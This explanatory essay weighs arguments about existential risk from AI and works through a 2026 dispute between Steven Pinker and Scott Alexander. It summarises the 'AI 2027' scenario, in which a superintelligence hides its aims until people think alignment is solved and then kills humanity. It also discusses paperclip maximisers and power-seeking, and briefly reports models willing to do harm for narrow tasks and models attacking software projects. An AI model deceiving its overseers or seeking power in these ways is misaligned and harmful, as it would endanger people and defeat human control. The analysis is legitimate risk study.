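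Yudkowsky also complains that lists of stages leave out other routes to the same result. The blogger gave 2.6% to misaligned AI alone, and another 8% in the same review to people using AI for catastrophic ends. Harms adds that a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most superintelligences were friendly, and that people could gradually lose power without any AI attacking them. All of these would count towards the extinction claim, which doesn't specify how the disaster happens.

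Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If they give 70% or 80% to a stage that deserves 99%, someone can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Harms shows that multiplying probabilities can also make extinction look likely. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year with superintelligence, multiplying over a hundred years implies a 63% chance of extinction.

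Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is still valid if each one is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. The product is then the probability that all the stages happen. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people dismiss a calculation without finding a mistake in it, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project used the method all the time. A critic of a multi-stage estimate should say which stage has the wrong figure or which route to the outcome is missing.

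In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political writer Richard Hanania argues for scepticism on the grounds that the sceptics need to be right only once. If there are ten arguments against doom and each has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. He then lists eight arguments that he finds plausible, with probabilities that he says he made up. They include the claims that alignment is easy (30%), that AI won't seek power unless somebody programs it to (25%), that great intelligence brings little advantage (25%), that people misunderstand what intelligence is (35%) and that research will stall (35%). Together, the eight leave a 12% chance of doom.

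He is right that many weak objections can make a strong case. But the calculation treats them as independent, and he concedes that some overlap. For example, alignment could be easy because AI doesn't seek power by itself. He also says that the two arguments about intelligence are similar. Removing the less probable objection from each pair raises the estimated chance of doom from 12% to about 22%. The calculation also requires that each objection, if true, be enough to prevent disaster by itself, and it isn't obvious that a machine would be harmless just because extra intelligence helped it less than people expect.

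One of Hanania's readers reversed the argument. There may be many ways for AI to kill everyone, and only one has to work. With ten independent ways at 20% each, the probability of doom would be 89%. Both calculations are correct if their assumptions are, so the estimate depends on which events would prevent disaster, which would cause it, and how independent they are.

Hanania estimates a 12% chance that AI is an existential danger. His later figure of 4% is the chance that AI is such a danger and that people can do something about it, which matters for choosing a policy. He thinks 4% is high enough for some people to work on the problem.

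### What past alarms add

Many people distrust the extinction claim because they have heard similar warnings before. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's predictions about overpopulation and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Yudkowsky himself once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, but a record of failed predictions might reasonably lower a reader's prior.

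How far it should do so depends on which alarms the reader counts. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in health and environmental regulation that somebody had described as overreactions. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and extra planting of corn in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than officials feared. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still too uncertain to tell.

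The figure of four out of 88 doesn't measure how often alarms turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner began with supposed false alarms rather than with all alarms. They also counted a case only if a government had regulated the risk and scientists were later highly confident that there had been none. This excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government had restricted the vaccine. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their study is good evidence that people often call an alarm false too soon, but it doesn't show how likely a new alarm is to be true.

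According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more likely to be valid than those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest, which is one more reason not to judge the extinction claim by its tone.

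But a prior of 18 out of 31 would be far too high for the end of the world. Those warnings were about products such as pesticides and drugs, whose harms scientists could test for in animals or look for in hospital records. Predictions of global catastrophe have been far less accurate. During the Cold War, Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear weapons left humanity only three possible futures, none of which has happened: extinction, a return to barbarism after enormous loss of life, or a single world government.

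Nobody would be left to count a prediction of extinction that came true, so the record would contain only failures even if the risk had been high. Adding up such failures therefore doesn't show that the chance of extinction is nearly zero. Russell's argument is more informative because two of his three futures would have left survivors, who could have confirmed that he was right. He overlooked at least one other possibility, an uneasy peace between armed states, and people who list the possible outcomes of superintelligence may also have overlooked some. Fear of nuclear war may itself have helped to prevent one, in which case a failed prediction doesn't prove that there was no danger.

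In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the comparison chosen. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, and each time the earlier species disappeared, which suggests a risk of about 100%. The second comparison is shakier than he makes it sound, since a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't been killed off. But the first is hardly better, because no earlier invention could make plans of its own.

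A reader who can't choose between comparisons can give each a weight, though the result then depends mostly on the weights. Suppose the reader takes the risk to be 0.1% if superintelligence is like other inventions and 90% if it is like a successor species. With 95% of the weight on inventions, the combined risk is about 4.6%, nearly all of it from the comparison the reader finds less convincing. Raising that weight to 99% lowers the combined risk to about 1%. The record of past alarms can help a reader estimate the risk that remains when a particular argument fails, but it can't supply one correct figure.

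### When a precaution is worth its cost

A reader doesn't need one correct figure to make a decision. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the harm the precaution would avert, exceeds its cost. If p is the probability of disaster, r the share of that risk that the precaution removes, L the loss in a disaster and C the cost, the rule is:

> p × r × L > C

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US annual output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output every year on reducing the risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.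 For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a 0.3% risk of death.

A rough version of the calculation shows where the threshold lies. Take output per head as $100,000 a year, a little above the American figure, and ignore interest and growth. A programme that costs 1% of output for twenty years costs each person $20,000. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points. A restriction on AI that cost 10% of output over the same period would have to lower the risk by 2 points. This is the share of the risk that each would need to remove, using the estimates reached above:

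| Estimated risk | Costs 1% of output | Costs 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 2% | 21% |
| 4.8% | 4% | 42% |
| 1.1% | 18% | Cannot pay |
| 0.1% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

The two sceptical readers who put the risk at 9.5% and 4.8% have little reason to disagree about the cheaper programme, though they might well disagree about the restriction. The reader who puts the risk at 1.1% should reject the restriction on these terms but still support the programme if it could remove about a fifth of the risk.

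Anyone weighing a precaution has to count the benefits it would prevent. Hanania expects AI to be a great benefit if it doesn't destroy the world, and fears that frightened politicians would delay it indefinitely, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. He also suggests that a world without better intelligence might be destroyed by a pandemic or a nuclear war. If so, a ban would carry its own risk of extinction, which anyone judging the ban would have to subtract from the risk it removes.

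A common objection is that this rule would let a tiny probability of a vast harm justify anything. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a one in a trillion chance would outweigh every other concern. This resembles a well-known objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because even a slim chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything on Earth.

This objection succeeds against anyone who justifies a shutdown by multiplying a negligible probability by an enormous number of future lives. It has much less force against Jones, who counts only living people, assigns their lives the usual monetary value, and discusses risks of around 1%. Ord and colleagues also answer a version of it. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel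 out. There is a proposed mechanism by which superintelligence could kill everyone, so critics can't rely on the same cancellation. They need to show that the mechanism is very unlikely to work or that a precaution would be about as dangerous.

### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't put such probabilities into the calculation at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. An insurer can count past accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough to superintelligence. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids with a physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the institutions around it. That leaves personal judgement, and people's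 judgements vary enormously.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions gave 0.38%.

Forecasters' track records don't show whom to trust about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet on a mixture of ordinary events, telling the two apart would take something like a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

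Asking language models for an estimate does not settle the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models gave an average of 10.2%, with nine out of ten between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human experts did not converge. But language models are trained on much of the same writing, so their agreement may reflect one opinion repeated many times. The typical estimate also rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, and it is hard to say whether the expensive models' estimates are more accurate.

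All this is a good case against treating anybody's percentage as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as small. Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it for arguing that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, and that people should therefore go ahead. Alexander replies that if a starship a hundred miles long were approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would be a reason to worry.

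Ignorance about a risk is no reason to assume safety, but Alexander goes too far when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone equally uncertain whether the starship's crew would attack, trade or fly past could give each a third. Alexander makes a similar point himself when he objects to Cowen's many possibilities, since anyone can make one outcome look unlikely by inventing more alternatives.

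Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers, Aryeh Englander, asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepts their test for policies but would add that a policy should also help if the risk is high. That seems a fair addition, since a policy that works only when the danger is small isn't robust.

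Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. They believe a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates to everyone else. A reader who puts the risk at 9.5% could accept this principle and support spending on safety research while opposing a ban. But if the danger is real, governments that follow the principle might have to wait for a level of agreement that comes only after the disaster.

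Another reader pointed out a problem with using any overall probability of doom in the decision rule. For an asteroid, people can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, and each forecaster has to guess how much of that work to include. Two people who both say 5% may therefore disagree about how much a new law would reduce the risk. A government considering a law needs to estimate the risk both with and without it.

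## A worked assessment: Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

A quarrel between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 involves every step described so far. Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, calls most stories of AI catastrophe preposterous. Alexander, the blogger, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between 20% and 33%. They had been on good terms, and Pinker (2021) wrote that a typical essay by Alexander was deeper, better reasoned, better referenced and wittier than 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media.

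### The challenge and the replies

On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time. Six days later, Pinker announced in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that he would delope (fire into the ground to end a duel). He wrote that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He apologised for any unintended offence but stood by the word "preposterous".

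Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because California forbids duels. He said he would answer the four arguments in Pinker's letter and then impugn Pinker's honour. On 23 November Pinker published a 52-minute essay. Its first heading is "Really? Really?", which Alexander had said he wanted to ask Pinker on stage after each sentence.

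Pinker had held these views for years. He was sceptical of AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* he wrote that anyone can easily invent a catastrophe in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations". In June 2022 he argued with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about what larger language models would be able to do. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then a leading model, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. A month later Aaronson wrote that a main source of their disagreement had turned out to be whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept at all.

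Pinker was harsher in 2023, in emails that began as a discussion of an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania published the exchange in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, reprints a paragraph in which Pinker accuses the worriers of a "bad epistemic habit". He says they start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones until they are far beyond anything plausible.

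### What each man is claiming

They agree on more than the insults suggest. Pinker's letter appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist, goes through the long pieces by both men and finds that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. (The agreement about a ban may be temporary. Robbins also says that Alexander sees only two futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.)

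Their main statements, with a few that come from Robbins's account, sort like this:

| | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | AI has real dangers, but most doom scenarios are preposterous | AI has a 20% to 33% chance of wiping out humanity |
| Argument | Intelligence is a set of mechanisms; AI depends on people for chips and electricity; long chains of guesses compound ignorance | Each generation of models is more capable; nothing puts a ceiling near human level; AI can acquire goals its builders did not intend |
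| Motive | The worriers belong to a community that prides itself on brainpower | Pinker is being stubborn |
| Tone | "Preposterous", "jumped the shark" | "Dishonorable" |
| Policy | Liability and payment for harm, among other safeguards | Limits on computing power |

Pinker concludes that most of the extinction scenarios are preposterous. That implies some are not, and one plausible route would be enough to support the extinction claim. To deny the claim, he also needs the premise that the remaining routes are very unlikely. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces a podcast with Pinker by saying that he thinks the arguments "deserve a lot more scrutiny", an even weaker position that Alexander could agree with.

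The difference between the two policies reflects the disagreement about extinction. Liability is a sensible remedy when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and it may encourage caution in general, but it depends on someone surviving to sue. Limits on computing power make most sense to someone who thinks the first really bad accident could kill everyone.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

In his letter, Pinker objects that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

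Even if he is right that there is no such quantity, the definition of superintelligence doesn't need one, because "nearly all mental work" is a list of jobs. A superintelligence could be a large collection of mechanisms, each better than a person at its own job, just as a department store with many separate departments can beat every small shop in town at nearly everything it sells.

Pinker's own definition of intelligence doesn't rule this out either. *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) collects reactions to that year's debate. One is a remark that his definition, "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", is almost exactly the one the AI pioneer John McCarthy gave decades ago. According to the post, this makes intelligence a relation between a device and its surroundings. So a machine might do very well in one environment and badly in another, as many do,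 but it might also attain more goals than people can in nearly every environment that matters to them.

Aaronson tried to avoid the definition. *Einstein-Years* (2022), a post by a blogger who knows theoretical physics, describes how he asked Pinker to imagine an AI that was just a simulation of Einstein's brain. Nobody can build one, but the idea is definite. One Einstein isn't a superintelligence, so the example supports the extinction claim only if there are a great many copies, or much faster ones.

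Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires nothing more philosophical. He also defends the idea of a single scale of intelligence. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and he cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says the pattern also holds for AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

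The comparison between models of different generations is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability than it looks. Twelve-year-olds are better than six-year-olds at both long division and football, but that doesn't show that one ability lies behind both. Alexander's argument doesn't need a single ability, though. If every skill improves from each model to the next, the machines are getting closer to superintelligence whatever the cause. Hanania suggested to Pinker in 2023 that arguments about *g* had primed people to imagine a single line running through all species and on to machines. That may explain why some people find the idea natural, but it doesn't tell us whether the idea is wrong.

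Pinker's point about experiments is the stronger half of his objection. If a takeover needs new inventions, waiting for experimental results would make it unlikely to happen within weeks, as in Luuk's model. The delay matters much less if the takeover can take twenty years. A machine also doesn't need to know everything to win, only more than the people trying to stop it.

### Paperclips, ambition and "AI 2027"

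In his letter, Pinker begins the list of preposterous scenarios with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his fullest reply to this "doomsday fear-mongering". He argues that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge.

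Using the word "stupid" here confuses ability with aims. Not caring whether its opponent enjoys the game doesn't make Stockfish stupid. But the rest of the sentence is a real argument, because it is a prediction about people. If no society would build a single-minded machine and give it power, then one way humanity could go extinct is ruled out, whether the machine's goal is paperclips or anything else.

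The record so far is mixed. Anthropic has admitted that some models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, so a sophisticated society does build such systems, in a mild form. But it hasn't yet put one in charge of anything like the world's factories.

Pinker's adjective fits the paperclip story as a forecast, and the story is a fair target when somebody offers it as one or uses it to frighten people. But it is usually told to show that a goal harmless in itself can be lethal if a powerful machine pursues it without limit, and any silly goal would make that point. Refuting the story does little to weaken MIRI's argument, which doesn't depend on a machine obeying a foolish instruction.

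Pinker's other regular complaint is that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", as he writes in *Possible Minds*. He is right that being clever doesn't imply wanting to dominate. Several readers commenting on a copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) complained that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would need some of the same means. One sceptical reader asked whether this was a core idea in AI or only in LessWrong's version of it, and another asked for a specific mistake.

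The alpha-male remark is a reasonable candidate. Pinker denies that ambition follows from intelligence, but the argument about power-seeking starts from goals. A system could seek power only because it helps achieve a goal, just as drivers buy fuel to get somewhere. Pinker could make a better objection, roughly the one Grace made, that most useful goals don't require much power.

Pinker's November essay criticizes a more recent work, the scenario "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors.

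Pinker is entitled to go after this. Alexander put his name to it, and its authors called it a forecast. Vivid details also make a story feel more likely, when every added detail can only make it less likely:

> P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If the AI Futures Project gained readers through the drones and the chemical spray, it can't complain when a critic examines them.

But the same inequality means that the critic can't show extinction is unlikely just by showing that one detailed story about it is. Suppose ten details of the story each have an even chance of coming true, given the ones before. The whole story then has a probability of about one in a thousand, but extinction by one route or another could still have a probability of 20%. Similarly, a family should still lock the house even if a burglar almost certainly won't come through the kitchen window at three in the morning.

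Pinker notes that 2027 was the authors' "modal (most likely) year" and that it was then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, people die in 2030, so 2027 can't be the modal year for the extermination. A modal year also may not be very likely. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 a 12% chance and every later year less has a mode of 2027, but thinks there is an 85% chance that the event will happen in another year or never. Pinker does mention that the authors' medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were "somewhat longer".

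A better objection to a scenario targets a detail that nearly every other scenario shares, as one of Pinker's does. According to Robbins, he argues that AI relies on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, and that this dependence is insurance against an apocalypse. If so, an AI that wiped out humanity would also destroy itself, whether it used a virus or a paperclip factory.

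This argument counts against the extinction claim, but how much depends on how long AI relies on people. The machines in "AI 2027" build their factories and solar panels before they kill people, so the story assumes that this reliance will end. Alexander's answer, in Robbins's account, is that people will hand over the power themselves. Neither position is silly, and which is right depends on how soon robots can mine, build and repair without human help, and on how much of that work people choose to give them.

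A reader who finds the scenarios ridiculous should lower their estimate of the risk only a little, since a critic picked them. Conversely, Pinker is an able advocate for the view that extinction is very unlikely, so a reader who was new to his case and found all of it bad should become somewhat more worried. With the figures used earlier for an able advocate, a 10% credence in the extinction claim would rise to about 18%. But his points about experiments and electricity aren't bad, so the rise should be smaller. Anyone who had already read him in 2018 or 2022 has little reason to change their estimate.

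### Honour and bad habits

Pinker says in his letter that attacking an idea shouldn't be confused with attacking a person, and that he has never called Alexander "paranoid". Alexander's complaint was wider. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that the worriers are afraid only because they are male, and that people with their unconventional lifestyles can't be trusted.

The 2023 paragraph contains both an argument and a diagnosis. The argument is that each new assumption adds to our ignorance. The diagnosis, which resembles those of Lewis's Bulver, is that this way of reasoning is "an occupational hazard" of a community that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower. Even if the diagnosis is accurate, a reader would still have to check the assumptions one by one.

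Pinker also writes there that the worriers ignore the "messy and unanticipatable nuisances" of the world. Those nuisances would get in the way of both an AI's plans and people's safety plans, so an unpredictable world isn't reassuring by itself.

Alexander is no gentler. He calls Pinker's public writing dishonorable, says he would enjoy watching him squirm, and attributes Pinker's persistence to stubbornness. None of this bears on the risk from superintelligence. Financial motives hardly come up, though Alexander discussed the companies' motives in another essay later that month.

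Pinker also makes a separate argument about how frightening talk affects people. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes the passage about "the drumbeat of doom" in his 2018 book, which cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the grim outlook meant they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

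That result doesn't show that the gloom caused the selfishness, and it couldn't show that the gloom was mistaken. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replies similarly to Pinker's worry that AI safety wastes resources. Spending on it is a waste only if the risk isn't serious, which is what the two sides dispute.

### What failed forecasts show about a critic

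Alexander's most effective pages are about Pinker's record. He says that at each stage from 2019 onwards, Pinker seemed to think it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that language models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

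Alexander chose these examples, and a complete record might favor Pinker more. The 2023 remark is also hard to score, because something can improve enormously without improving exponentially. But Pinker's guess about the trophies was clear and wrong, and it concerned exactly what he and Alexander were disputing.

A failed forecast lowers the weight of the forecaster's word. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives the extinction claim a credence of 10% and then learns that Pinker dismisses it. The reader thinks he would dismiss an unreal danger 90% of the time and a real one 30% of the time. His dismissal therefore brings the credence down:

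> (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

Now the reader learns about the trophies and decides that Pinker would dismiss a real danger 80% of the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.8 raises the estimate to about 9%. That is more than double the previous estimate, but only because the reader no longer draws much reassurance from Pinker's dismissal. The estimate can't pass 10% this way unless Pinker is more likely to dismiss a danger when it is real than when it isn't, and nobody has suggested that.

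The failed forecasts don't establish any danger. They were about ability, while much of Pinker's case is about what goals machines would have and whether people could control them. He may still be right about those questions despite being wrong about ability. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also treated ability and danger separately in the 2022 discussions. He sided with Pinker about GPT-3's blunders, but said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

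The progress that Pinker failed to predict directly affects the forecast of extinction, regardless of who predicted it. Suppose it raises the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence from 50% to 80%, and that a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The forecast of extinction then rises from 10% to 16%. The extinction claim doesn't change, because it is about what would happen if somebody built one.

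Those who warn of doom have also made wrong predictions, and the same rule applies to them. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. When that war came, armies almost never used chemical weapons. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

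Pinker has a list too, which includes the population bomb and the millennium bug, although it also includes Pandora and Frankenstein, who are fictional characters rather than failed forecasters. Lists like these are a reason to discount a forecaster's confidence. But as Freitas-Groff says, past mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing every worry about the future. By the same reasoning, Pinker's past mistakes don't prove that he is wrong again.

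### Better models and the missing ceiling

Alexander begins his positive case by noting that each generation of models has been more capable than the last. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. "At some point," he writes, "this intelligence will exceed human intelligence."

That doesn't follow from the trend alone. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on keep growing but never reach 1. To conclude that machines will pass us, Alexander must also claim that there is no ceiling at or below the human level, and he does. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but says no compelling argument puts the limit at any particular point.

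Biology gives this some support. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Aaronson said he saw no reason to believe that the human brain is the most intelligent thing physics allows. Mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal have limited the brain, and a data centre can be much larger.

Another argument for a ceiling is that language models learn largely from what people have written, so they might level off at about the standard of the best human writers. This would be a serious objection if there weren't already evidence against it from mathematics. Alexander points out that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that nobody had managed to answer. But in mathematics a machine can check whether a proof is right. Practice may help less in politics or business, where results come slowly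 and people disagree about how to judge them.

Alexander is right, then, that Pinker has no good reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. But there could still be a ceiling there that nobody has discovered. The lack of any argument for one makes superintelligence look quite likely eventually, but it doesn't establish when it would arrive.

The trend also isn't evidence about the machines' goals. GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, but that alone doesn't make it more or less inclined to harm people. For this part of the case, Alexander needs his separate argument that AI can acquire goals its builders didn't intend. Robbins, in the character of Ayn Rand, replies that a machine wants nothing because it isn't alive. But the models that attacked real software projects in 2026 did so whether or not they wanted anything. Those attacks are much better evidence for Alexander's argument about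 unintended goals than any comparison of GPT versions, though they don't show that a superintelligence would have goals that leave no room for people.

### One in five, one in three and "moods with decimal points"

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at one in five in one essay and one in three in another. The higher figure comes from an essay explaining why Alexander is not as much of a doomer as some. Robbins gives 25% to 30%, and quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Harford (2026), an economist, makes a similar complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*, asking why not "just make up a number" if the considerations are too tangled to keep in your head.

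The phrase is funny, and it's partly deserved because an estimate that moves between 20% and 33% isn't a measurement. Aaronson, who took Alexander's side in 2022, put the risk at about 5% to 10%, according to one of Hanania's readers.

But this objection counts only against the estimates, not against the claim. If nobody can justify 25%, nobody can justify 0.1% either, and "preposterous" is itself an estimate of a very low probability. Pinker also compares Alexander's figure with the betting odds on Marco Rubio becoming the Republican candidate in 2028. That contest will happen only once, so he evidently accepts that a probability can be meaningful for a one-time event. The odds on Rubio are better founded, though, because gamblers have watched many nominations and lose money when they are wrong.

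Pinker writes in his letter that bets should be about verifiable predictions, which suggests a way to tell a belief from a mood. Nobody could collect a bet after extinction, but the sceptic can pay first. Leaving interest aside, someone who puts extinction by a certain date at 20% should be willing to take $80 now and pay back $100 after that date if people are still around. Alexander's estimate is weak on this point because, according to Pinker, Alexander has given no dates, and without a deadline nobody can arrange the bet or score the forecast. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is easier to hold him to.

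One can still ask what a person would have to believe to arrive at Alexander's range. Take the earlier case of an argument that makes extinction 95% likely if it is sound, with a 5% risk remaining if it isn't. If *a* is the probability that the argument is sound, the total is:

> 0.95 × a + 0.05 × (1 − a)

This comes to 20% when *a* is about 17%, and to 33% when *a* is about 31%. So someone who thinks MIRI's case is probably wrong can still reach Alexander's range, provided they also think a fair amount of risk remains without it. A critic who put *a* at 2% and the remaining risk at 0.1% would get about 2%.

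Alexander's figure is also a forecast, so it already includes the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will, he must put the risk from an actual superintelligence at between 25% and 42%. His arguments about GPT numbers and ceilings can support only the 80%. The estimate of 25% to 42% has to rest on arguments about goals and control, so a critic should focus on those.

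For many decisions, the width of the range doesn't matter. On the rough figures used earlier, a restriction that cost 10% of output for twenty years would have to remove 2 percentage points of risk to justify its cost. Those 2 points are a tenth of Alexander's lower figure and about a seventeenth of his higher one. If the true risk were below 2%, even removing all of it would not be enough. Policy depends on whether the risk is nearer to 20% or 1%, and neither man's best argument settles that.

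| Step | What it finds for Pinker | What it finds for Alexander | Question left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claim, argument and policy | "Most scenarios are preposterous" falls short of denying the claim | "Models keep improving" falls short of supporting it | Is any route to extinction plausible? |
| Weigh the arguments | Weak on paperclips and ambition, better on experiments and electricity | Needs no single scale of intelligence | How long will AI depend on people? |
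| Discount motive and tone | His diagnosis of the community is no evidence | Pinker's failed forecasts cost him authority and prove no danger | Who has a good record on AI's goals? |
| Test against evidence | Wrong about ability | Right about ability so far, with less evidence about goals | Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people? |
| Estimate the risk | His objection to numbers also hits "preposterous" | 20% to 33% is a possible judgement, but has no deadline | Is the risk nearer to 20% or to 1%? |
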